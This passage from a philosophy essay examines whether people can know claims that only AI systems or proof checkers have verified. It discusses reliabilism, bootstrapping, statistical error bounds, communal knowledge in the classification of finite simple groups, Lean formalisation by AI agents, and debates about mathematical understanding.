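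Goldman's rule does not require *S* to know that the process is reliable, which some philosophers find too lenient. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) describes Ernest Sosa's added condition for beliefs based on instruments. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as having seen it give good results or having heard from others that it does. Durán and Formanek add a similar requirement. A researcher may rely on a simulation without first justifying the method, but she must give reasons if she claims that a verification procedure is reliable.

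Those reasons will cite further processes, which must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is unreliable if the program that generates its random starting positions does not produce random ones. Durán and Formanek accept that this makes a chain of reliable processes, and they say in a footnote that they cannot answer where it ends. A good part of their list consists of people comparing outputs with something they have found out for themselves. Reliabilism therefore still needs people to justify counting a process as reliable, though it seemed to remove the need for a person at the end of the chain.

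### Critics of computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives an example of an accurate algorithm that nobody should believe. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, and reported a score of roughly 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as a sign that the original result was sound. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which a face does not contain. He now asks for three types of evidence: technical performance, a proper connection with scientific knowledge, and the judgement of communities that have tested and argued about the algorithm.

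Suppose that 99 of every 100 proofs submitted to a journal are valid. A program that prints "valid" without opening the file will be right 99% of the time, but its verdicts are useless because it would print the same thing about the invalid proof. So a reliabilist needs to know how often a checker accepts false claims, as well as how often its verdicts are true.

Humphreys raised another difficulty, that a single error may be so bad that people should stop calling the algorithm reliable, even though it hardly changes the error rate. One example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds. Its guidance software, which had worked on Ariane 4, tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Durán argues in reply that such errors occur when one of the grounds for reliability is missing or inadequate, and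 that formal verification would have caught this one.

Humphreys's verdict seems right here, but perhaps not for his reason. The error was rare only in the good record built up on an earlier rocket. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the error would have been common if anyone had kept launching it without a repair.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilists attribute reliability to the computer alone, when it belongs to the computer and its user together. Their example is a robot that explores dangerous rooms and displays labels such as "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door. A developer who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable belief in another. They add that nobody has said how often a process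 must be right to count as reliable, and they think the answer depends on what is at stake. Most users cannot assess any of this and need someone to certify the system. The user then defers to the certifier about the system's reliability, so there is still a chain of deference, but it concerns the source instead of the claim.

When a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree, a computational reliabilist would side with whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that this is not enough, at present, to resolve such disagreements. Part of the difficulty is surely that comparing average reliability leaves out what the doctor has noticed about this patient. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that outside evidence alone can show that a system is reliable, and argues that features internal to the system are indispensable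 to its reliability.

### What a clean record shows

A critic can grant all of this and still accept that a belief from a reliable process may be knowledge. It is harder to explain how anyone finds out that a process is reliable when no one can check its claims. The obvious way is to test the process on claims that people can check, and extrapolate to the rest.

Suppose an AI system has answered 10,300 questions. People pick 300 of the answers at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, and errors occur independently of one another, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is

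(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of finding no errors in 300 checks falls to 5% when the error rate *p* is about 1%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the checks do not rule out a rate of nearly 1%, and at that rate the 10,000 unchecked answers would contain about 100 unidentified errors. A single error among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

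The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked without finding a mistake, so it falls slowly. To bring it down to one error in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 answers with no mistakes, three times the number they hoped to avoid checking.

All this assumes that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones. Random selection ensures this, but people cannot select at random from claims they have no way of checking. They check the ones they can, which tend to be shorter, easier or closer to familiar results. If a system gets 0.1% of short problems wrong and 5% of long ones, and people can only check short ones, all of the first 300 answers they check will be correct about 74% of the time. But if half of the 10,000 unchecked problems are long, about 255 of the unchecked answers will be wrong.

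Reliabilists have long faced a version of this difficulty, called the generality problem. One belief results from many types of process at once, and each type has its own success rate. The same answer might be classed as an answer by this system, as one of its answers about algebra, or as one of its answers longer than fifty pages. A biologist faces a similar decision if she believes one of AlphaFold's untested predictions because the program has done well on known protein structures. Those structures come from proteins that suited somebody's experiment. Her protein may be unsuited to such experiments, and she has to judge from her knowledge of chemistry whether that matters.

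A person can do better than her source if she is able to tell good answers from bad ones. Iizuka works this out for a chatbot that is right 60% of the time and a user who correctly sorts true from false 90% of the time. Out of 100 statements, 60 are true and she accepts 54 of them. She also accepts 4 of the 40 that are false. So 54 of the 58 statements she accepts are true, or 93%. In general, if the source is right with probability *a* and the user sorts correctly with probability *b*, the proportion of truths among what she accepts is

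ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

This is encouraging for everyday use, but when *b* is one half, she does no better than a coin toss, and the formula reduces to *a*. Someone who has no idea what a wrong answer would look like is therefore only as reliable as the source.

### Errors along a chain

Most claims depend on other claims. A new theorem uses older theorems, and a medical guideline cites trials that relied on laboratory tests. If a result depends on *n* claims, each independently right with probability *r*, the chance that all of them are right is *r* to the power *n*.

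| Links | Each 99% reliable | Each 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Even if a source is right 99 times in 100, a result that depends on a hundred of its claims is more likely than not to depend on at least one false one. To have 95% confidence in all hundred, we would need the source to be wrong no more than about once in 2,000 claims. By the earlier arithmetic, establishing that would take checking about 6,000 claims and finding no errors.

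The table is too pessimistic in some respects. When errors tend to occur together, more chains are free of errors than the multiplication suggests. Two errors can also cancel, as they did for Bertha, whose lies about animals made up for her misperceptions. A theorem may be true even if its proof relies on a false lemma, and mathematicians can often repair the proof. But a person who believes such a theorem before the repair is right by luck, and reliabilists don't count that as knowledge.

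Checks along the way help a good deal. When a doctor prescribes a drug and sees the patient's blood pressure fall, she has a little evidence that does not depend on the trial. People in a chain of deference get many such chances to check, most of them unplanned, while a program that takes its premises from another program's output may have only the chances that somebody built in.

### A source that vouches for itself

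Jonathan Vogel's example in "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) shows why people who cannot check a source's answers cannot use those answers as evidence that the source is reliable. Roxanne trusts the petrol gauge in her car, although she has no information about whether it works. In fact it works well. She never looks in the tank. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full, and she counts this as a case in which the gauge was right. After doing the same with many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

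Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to satisfy the reliabilist. Her eyesight is reliable, so she knows what the gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, so she knows how much petrol there is. Combining two known facts is harmless, and generalising from many cases normally is too. Yet she obviously has not found out that the gauge is reliable. Vogel concludes that something is wrong with reliabilism, because it lets Roxanne know so easily that the gauge is reliable.

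Stewart Cohen turned the point into a dilemma in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002). If a person can know things from a source before she knows that it is reliable, it seems that she can reason as Roxanne did. If she must first know that the source is reliable, she needs another source for that knowledge, and she must know that this one is reliable too. Cohen's problem also arises outside reliabilism, because other theories allow people to trust their senses without testing them first.

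A reliabilist can reply that Roxanne's method as a whole is unreliable, even though its parts are reliable, because anyone who used it on a broken gauge would also conclude that the gauge was reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes the condition her belief fails to meet, which Robert Nozick called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. This is a good reply, and it rules out some seemingly impressive evidence. If an AI system marks its own 300 answers by producing the same answers again, a perfect score is no evidence that they are true. A different system would be a better marker only if it did not tend to get the same questions wrong.

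Some self-tests are more informative than Roxanne's. If a system gives two incompatible answers to one question, at least one is wrong, so the test reveals an error even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. Passing such a test, when the system could have failed it, is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that makes the same mistake every time will also pass.

A reliabilist can still say that if an AI system is reliable about claims no one can check, then people who believe those claims may know them. If so, premise 1 is false. But those people cannot tell whether the system is reliable.

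### Claims that events test

People can sometimes check whether a source is reliable without understanding how it reaches its answers. Anyone can tell by Friday whether a forecast of rain on Thursday was right. Some AI systems now forecast the weather by learning patterns from decades of records instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of one such program, GraphCast, on weather it had not learned from. They compared it with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,380 measures, such as temperature or wind at a given height and a given number of days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of them, although no meteorologist had followed the computation behind its forecasts.

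Daily forecasts for a single town are checked more than 300 times a year, and there are thousands of weather stations. The checks are not all independent, since a storm that changes course unexpectedly will make the forecast wrong for every town in the area. But they cover hard cases as well as easy ones, because the forecaster cannot choose which days to be tested on. This removes most of the worry about extrapolating from convenient examples and makes weather forecasting about the best case there is for denying premise 1.

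A weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, but by then the user has already had to decide whether to take an umbrella. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that performance scores depend on knowing the right answers, which nobody has when making the decision, since anyone who had them would not need the prediction. The user relies instead on the record of earlier forecasts, which becomes less useful whenever the developers change the program or the climate changes.

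In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a broadly reliabilist view of AI systems. They hold that a system can give justified outputs without understanding what truth is, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. They also make falsifiability a condition for trusting it. The pairing is sensible, but some claims are much harder to falsify than others. If an AI system attributes an anonymous medieval poem to a known author, perhaps no document will ever turn up to settle the matter. The system could make thousands of such attributions without anyone finding out how many were wrong.

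Mathematics is an odd case because a counterexample can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years although it contained a serious mistake. Nobody could have exposed the mistake by finding a map that needs five colours, because there are none. Percy Heawood exposed it in 1890 by going through the proof itself and giving a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring fails.

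## The view that a community can know what no member has checked

Kempe's proof was short enough for one person to read, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it by going through it. Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, yet mathematicians cite the theorem freely. If they know the theorem is true, premise 1 cannot require that any one person has checked the whole proof.

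One way to keep the premise is to apply it to communities. A community then knows a claim only if its members have between them checked every part of its grounds, though no single member needs to have checked them all. This is the communal option in the choice Hardwig left open in 1985. Unlike reliabilism, it still rules out knowledge of a claim if any part of its grounds has not been checked by a person.

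### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing one after another gives a rotation of the same kind, and each has a rotation that undoes it. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as every whole number breaks down into primes.

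According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Mathematicians had to find these groups and also prove that there are no others. Ronald Solomon, a group theorist who has spent decades on the proof, pictures it as a million lines long in his lecture *All About the CFSG* (2017). The proof begins by assuming that some simple group is missing from the list and takes the smallest one. The last line shows that this group was on the list after all. In between, the proof divides the possibilities into cases, and if everyone overlooked a case, there could be a 27th sporadic group.

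*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, by the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), builds on the historian Alma Steingart's 2012 account of the project. Walter Feit and John Thompson settled the first large case in 1963, taking 255 pages to show that a simple group with an odd number of elements must belong to the simplest of the three families. Over a hundred mathematicians contributed to the whole proof. They had no manager, although a 16-step plan Daniel Gorenstein proposed in 1971 gave the later work some structure.

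In 1980 Gorenstein estimated the length of the proof at 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 the estimate was 10,000 to 15,000, and the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* now gives around 20,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Apparently even the experts were unsure which papers belonged to the proof. A contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof.

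Gorenstein dated the completion of the proof to February 1981, but one large case was still open. Most simple groups behave like groups of matrices, and group theorists divide the problem into four cases, according to whether the matrices are small or large and whether the number system their entries come from has odd or even size. The open case, the quasithin groups, is roughly the one with small matrices and a number system of even size. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on these groups, but it was never published and turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a two-volume proof of more than 1,000 pages, published in 2004. That year Jean-Pierre Serre complained, in a passage that Thomas Hales quotes in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), that he had been arguing for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem.

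After 2004, Koichiro Harada and Solomon filled in another omitted case, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *FormaTheoria*.

### The second-generation proof

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began rewriting the proof in the early 1980s. The original was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited articles that never appeared. Gorenstein died in 1992. In Solomon's progress report *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018), he expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. In a November 2020 email quoted in *Quantitative characterization of finite simple groups* (2023), he expected more than twelve volumes and a finish by 2025. Nie and colleagues still describe the work as continuing in August 2026.

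The new proof does not recheck everything in the old one. For example, it will cite Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups instead of treating them again. It also has its own list of errata, and Solomon said in 2017 that he and Lyons were still finding small gaps.

The people who understand the proof are getting old. Smith explained in 2015 why they wanted to write it down: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Some of the theorems they rely on were so familiar to specialists that nobody wrote them up. A friend of Solomon's received a referee's report warning that soon, if not already, no one would understand the proof. Steingart compares this to the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, which could happen if everyone with the practical skill to build them died, even if the documents survived.

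### What the community can know

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell separate knowing that the theorem is true from knowing its proof. A person can know that the theorem is true because somebody reliable told her, or because she has proved it, which includes working through somebody else's proof. To know the proof, she has to understand its shape and main steps and be able to carry out most of them. No individual has proved the classification or knows its proof in this sense.

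Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community of group theorists knows the theorem. When people say that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle, they mean that one employee can write the software, another can make the fuel, and so on until every part of the job is covered. They don't mean that every employee knows how to build one, or that NASA has a mind. Similarly, each group theorist in 2004 understood his or her own part of the proof, and some of them knew how the parts fitted together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell add in a footnote that several authors of the proof had died by then, so the community may have to include the dead. This doesn't affect premise 1, because someone who checked a lemma in 1965 has still checked it, but the dead can't answer questions or correct mistakes.

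That matters because the proof contains many mistakes. Group theorists call most of them "local" errors, meaning an expert could repair them with existing methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof *fixable* if the relevant community could easily correct all its errors, and they note that a proof may stop being fixable when its experts die. It is also hard to tell in advance which errors are local. Supplying the missing quasithin proof took 1,000 pages, so it was not an easy repair.

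Gorenstein's other defence was that so many people had worked on simple groups, from so many directions, that someone would have noticed a missing group. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls a belief coverage-supported when people hold it because they would have heard if it were false, as when they assume that their country is not at war. The inference is good only if somebody competent is looking, has had time to find out, and would report the discovery to people who would receive it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that group theorists could not have known in 1980 that the proof was free of serious errors. They leave open whether anyone knows it now, because they are unsure how many people have rechecked the long papers and because mathematicians do not systematically publish the errors they find.

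Thompson was not confident that a missing group would turn up. Solomon recalled that a colleague asked Thompson to imagine St Peter barring him from heaven until he found the one group the classification had missed. Asked whether he would ever find it, Thompson said, "Absolutely not. No chance."

### How much referees read

The communal version of premise 1 requires that some member, who may be the author, has checked each part. Ideally, at least one other person has read it too. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper by Jonathan Alperin, Richard Brauer and Gorenstein, but admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and when an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

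Fong and Gorenstein wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes papers after publication, so their admissions are not direct evidence of what journal referees do. But Habgood-Coote and Tanswell cite two studies, by Geist and colleagues (2010) and Line Andersen (2017), as indicating that referees quite commonly accept papers without going through every detail. In Steingart's account, group theorists made up for this by relying on authors' reputations, so they were checking the source of the claim, as de Branges's colleagues did when they doubted him.

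Small error rates add up over this many papers, as they do along any chain. If each of 500 papers independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all 500 were sound would be less than 1%.

For some parts of the classification, perhaps only their authors have followed every step. This technically satisfies the communal premise, but it is a much weaker check than most people imagine when they hear that mathematicians have proved something.

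### Parts that only a machine has checked

In the cases so far, a human has at least written every part. Philosophers disagree about when a community knows something, and their accounts lead to different conclusions when only a machine has checked one of the parts.

In "Social Knowing" (2010), Alexander Bird gives a functional account on which, roughly, a community knows a claim when its institutions have produced it, filtered it for truth and made it available for further work. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery in a journal. The scientist dies, and everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it. Bird thinks that science still knows the result, because anyone who needs it can look it up. On this account, at least the theorems that the ageing group theorists have written down would still be known after they die.

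Miller and Freiman note that Bird counts software and laboratory equipment among the things scientists depend on. A proof checker could be one more filter, so a part that only a machine has checked is no special problem for him. But if the filter does not have to be a person, Bird has given up premise 1 even for communities. His view is reliabilism about institutions, and it shares reliabilism's difficulty of finding out how good the filters are.

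Other philosophers require that the members themselves have justified beliefs. Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), requires roughly that enough of the members whose opinions count justifiably believe the claim, on coherent evidence. She rejects Bird's verdict about the forgotten paper. If a machine checked part of a proof, her account still requires us to ask whether each mathematician is justified in believing that part on the basis of the machine's check, so moving from persons to communities doesn't help.

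Jeroen de Ridder's view is the closest to the communal premise. In "Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge" (2014) he argues that scientific knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so heavily that they have the justification for a result only as a group. The classification fits this account well. But if no scientist has examined some part of a result, pooling what the scientists have will not supply the missing justification. A defender could count the machine as a member of the collective, but she would then be treating what it does as checking, which premise 3 denies.

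Philosophers also disagree about how large such a community can be. According to Miller and Freiman, K. Brad Wray allows that small research teams can know things their members do not, but thinks that scientists in general depend on one another too loosely to know things collectively. On his view, the looser network behind the whole classification might not know it, even though Aschbacher and Smith might jointly know their theorem about quasithin groups.

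*Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (2014) is a collection of open problems that its editors reissue every few years. In the 21st issue, the editors list some AI solutions as unverified and invite readers to confirm them or find mistakes. They will mark a solution as proper if someone confirms it and delete it if someone finds a mistake. The communal premise recommends this policy, though the editors may simply be cautious about programs that often make mistakes.

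### When the parts do not fit

Suppose one team proves a claim for every whole number below 1,000 and another proves it for every whole number above 1,000. Referees check both papers line by line and find no errors, but neither paper covers 1,000 itself, so the community does not know that the claim holds for all whole numbers. The case that Harada and Solomon repaired was an omission of this sort.

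A defender can reply that "these cases are all the cases" is itself part of the grounds, so someone must check that too. In Hardwig's network this was D's job, and Kappel likewise gives one person the job of understanding how the premises support the conclusion. The reply is right, but it limits how far a community can divide up the work. If several people each check how some of the parts fit, someone still has to check that their results fit together, so eventually one person needs an outline of the whole. This is easier than it sounds, because she can work from the statements of the theorems and leave the proofs to others.

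But statements depend on definitions, which vary from book to book. Nie and colleagues used AI agents to translate parts of the classification into Lean, including the theorem of Feit and Thompson. The agents started from three books, followed the references to twelve more sources, and produced over 994,000 lines in about seven months. Two of the books, which together give a modern proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem, define a "type I" subgroup differently. One requires a certain condition to hold for every member of a family of subgroups, the other for at least one member. Someone could check each book separately and find nothing wrong, but results about subgroups that meet the stronger definition could not simply be used to prove a theorem about those that meet the weaker one. In this case, a standard theorem shows that the two definitions are equivalent, and the agents proved a lemma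 connecting them.

The agents also made a mistake of their own in translating one theorem, by putting its conclusions among its assumptions. No check of the theorem alone had caught this. Lean correctly accepted the proof, since any statement follows from itself. The problem appeared only when the agents needed the theorem for a later result and could not apply it without first proving its conclusions.

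The agents changed 284 of the 10,417 definitions and theorems in the sections concerned to resolve conflicts of this kind. Two sections of one book, the two that relied most heavily on material from other sections, accounted for 192 of the changes. Across the fourteen sections of that part of the book, the share of items changed correlated at 0.86 with the number of links to other sections and at 0.61 with the number of items in the section. One conflict can require many changes, so these figures are not a count of errors. But they suggest that much of the trouble is in how the sections fit together, which a specialist checking one section is least likely to examine.

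At every step of a proof, Lean checks that the assumptions of the theorem being applied hold under the definitions actually in use. No community of mathematicians has ever checked this so thoroughly. But if only Lean has checked how the parts fit together, the communal premise implies that the community does not know the theorem, even if people have read every part.

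## The view that knowledge needs human understanding

Suppose Lean has accepted every part of a long proof, and how the parts fit together, but nobody has read any of it. Some mathematicians and computer scientists hold that the theorem is not yet part of mathematical knowledge, however reliable Lean may be, because nobody has understood the reasons for it. They accept premise 3, but want premise 1 to require that someone understand why the claim is true.

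### A proof as a message

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave the best-known early argument of this kind in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They were attacking program verification, whose supporters hoped to prove by formal logic that computer programs do what they should. These supporters reasoned that proofs could make programmers sure of their programs, just as proofs make mathematicians sure of their theorems.

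DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis replied that this gets mathematics wrong, because a proof by itself makes nobody certain. A mathematician who thinks she has a proof explains it to a colleague, who looks for holes. If the colleague finds none, she writes it up and referees read it. Other people then simplify it, generalise it and use it in proofs of their own. A false theorem will probably cause problems along the way, so people grow confident in a theorem that causes none. They therefore saw a proof as a message that people come to believe by discussing, checking and using it. They argued that people cannot come to believe a formal verification this way, because it consists of page after page of trivial steps that nobody wants to read or explain to a friend.

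This plausibly explains how mistakes come to light, but on this account reading is valuable because it catches errors. Readers sometimes miss them, and the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. If a program catches more errors than readers do, the argument gives no reason to prefer readers.

The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston had a different reason for wanting people to read proofs. In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), he argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are a means to it. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Thurston's remark that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

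Thurston gave his own early career as an example. He proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most people had left the field. He thought they left partly because his papers gave proofs without conveying how he thought, and partly because outsiders heard that he was finishing the subject off. The theorems were correct and anyone could cite them, but fewer people were left who understood the field.

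Thurston also discussed the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought it arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He therefore took it for granted that people could know the theorem was true without understanding a proof of it.

### True, known and understood

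It is easy to confuse three claims about a theorem: that it is true, that someone knows it is true, and that someone understands why it is true. A case that Weinreich (2026) discusses for another purpose in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* shows how much the last two can differ. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps from a space of two or more complex dimensions to itself. It stated that if such a map has an inverse near every point, it has an inverse on the whole space. In 2026 Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, produced a counterexample in three dimensions. Weinreich notes that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand but that it is much harder to see where it came from.

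Anyone who does the algebra knows, without deferring to anyone else, that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Yet they may have no idea why this formula works when a century of attempts had failed. If knowledge always needed understanding, they would not know that the conjecture is false, and that conclusion is hard to believe.

A defender could reply that she does understand why it is false, because she has followed every step of the calculation. But if following the steps is enough, the view requires only that a person check the claim directly, so it is no stricter than premise 1. To be a separate view, it must require more, such as the ability to explain the idea or use it on another problem, and she can do neither.

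The number theorist Peter Sarnak, quoted in Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), also treats knowledge and understanding as separate. He predicts that an AI prover with no access to outside data or theory would fail to prove most theorems whose proofs rely on a developed body of theory. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians would be left knowing that important statements are true "but not understanding why", and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

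### Specification, regress and usefulness

DeMillo and Lipton returned to their argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* in November 2026, a month after OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. They make a stronger claim than Thurston did, that a machine proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". Their arguments concern specification, regress and usefulness.

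The argument from specification starts from the fact that Lean can only check a statement in its own language, so someone has to translate the problem first. DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the danger with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler took it for granted in 1750 that solids have no holes or hollows, and mathematicians spent about a century working out which solids the formula covers. An AI system's definitions may have similar gaps, so it could give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians who look at OpenAI's manuscripts must spend days on the definitions before starting on the proofs.

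This worry is serious, but it concerns whether the theorem people care about is true. To settle it, someone has to understand the statement and its definitions, but need not understand the proof, which is usually far longer. DeMillo and Lipton are right, though, that the definitions for an open problem can themselves take a lot of delicate work.

Understanding the proof does help indirectly, by making mistakes easier to notice. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, imagine an AI system working on Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the system wrongly allows zero, it can "disprove" the theorem by setting a = 0 and b = c. Anyone who read that proof would see the mistake at once, but the same mistake in a proof nobody could follow might go unnoticed for years.

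The regress argument is about trusting the checker. A mathematician who relies on Lean also relies on its kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel into a running program, and the operating system. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could add hidden instructions to the programs it builds that inspecting their source code would not reveal. DeMillo and Lipton also point to errors found in Lean itself in 2026. In formal logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single false statement in a shared library could let a program prove any statement. They call this danger a "Single Point of Collapse".

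If the argument works, it shows that mathematicians may not know what they think they know, but not that this is because they lack understanding. Human readers are also fallible, and when a checker is fallible, the natural response is to check it more thoroughly.

Understanding offers some protection that a formal check does not. Klowden and Tao observe that a wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but that someone can probably repair the proof if it has a clear strategy. A mathematician who proved that 1 = 2 would also conclude that she had made a mistake, rather than use the result to deduce the Riemann hypothesis. These are good reasons to want people who understand the proofs, but they support understanding as a kind of evidence, which other evidence might replace.

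DeMillo and Lipton's argument from usefulness assumes that the translation is right and the checker perfect. Even then, they argue, Lean outputs only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. People value a proof because they can use its techniques elsewhere, which they cannot do if they cannot read it. DeMillo and Lipton write that hearing that a machine has solved a problem gives no more insight than hearing that a supercomputer can calculate π to the trillionth digit.

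The comparison seems to count against the view that knowledge needs understanding. Nobody understands why that digit is what it is, but people know it, and knowledge of little use is still knowledge. DeMillo and Lipton come close to accepting this near the end, where they allow that machine proofs, Lean verifications and public examination "all offer different grounds for rational inference".

Knowing only that a theorem is true can also be useful. Many published results begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody goes through the literature removing these conditions, and that the results remain valid either way. That is correct, but if the hypothesis were false, the results would give no reason to believe their conclusions. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which never errs if a generalised form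 of the Riemann hypothesis is true. A verified proof of the generalised hypothesis would show that the test never errs, even if nobody could follow the proof. Other computer scientists have since found a test that needs no such assumption, but it is slower in practice.

### What remains after verification

In an essay based on his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve problems. The obvious goal is to produce as many solutions as possible, but some would be wrong, so someone also has to verify them. A verified proof may still be incomprehensible, so someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and accept it, which the author can encourage but cannot do for them. Finally, over years, the result enters the textbooks in its most natural form, alongside related results.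 Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and thinks it is the most valuable.

AI speeds up producing and verifying proofs much more than the later stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up, which he calls "proof indigestion". He sees signs of this at a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some of the submitters say they are not qualified to judge it.

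Tao thinks mathematicians should treat a verified proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This position resembles DeMillo and Lipton's but is weaker, because Tao is not suggesting that the theorem is in doubt. He writes that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. He calls the work incomplete because several stages of it remain. Someone who follows his rule could therefore know that a theorem is true and still reject the paper.

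Tao was one of 25 Fields medallists who published a joint statement on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned" and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Mathematicians set problems largely to develop their students' skills, and they spread ideas by talking and writing to one another, which all takes time.

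El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* also reports the mathematicians' warning that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the fertile ground for new ideas instead of giving life to them. They also complained that companies announce solutions too quickly to identify the new methods or credit earlier work. Weinreich reports that 8,000 people had endorsed the statement by late September.

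In these passages the medallists share Thurston's complaint that a field can gain theorems and lose understanding. They do not complain that the verdicts are wrong, or that nobody can know whether they are right. Thurston's complaint gives mathematicians a reason to care about how AI companies behave, but it does not support a stricter version of premise 1.

It also leaves open who should do the explaining. AI systems may learn to explain their proofs. Tao says they now tend to dwell on trivialities and rush past the new idea, but he expects their exposition to improve considerably. He also worries that good AI writing could hide where a proof is difficult. In a human proof, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and a reader learns to slow down there. If an AI system removes these traces, the proof may be easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao gives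 the example of the mathematician Jean Bourgain, whose papers infuriated him when he was young, but working through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

Weinreich doubts that reading anyone's explanation is enough. He thinks mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and he opposes any use of AI in mathematics. He points out that Tao published a "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample and disclosed that it reported AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws without having played chess.

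The comparison is unfair to readers, because the novice could not explain a single move, while someone who has studied an explanation may be able to answer questions about it and use the idea elsewhere. If she can, she has understood it, whoever wrote it. Most students learn most of their mathematics from proofs they did not write, though Weinreich may well be right that they would learn more by writing their own.

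### Whether people can read the proofs

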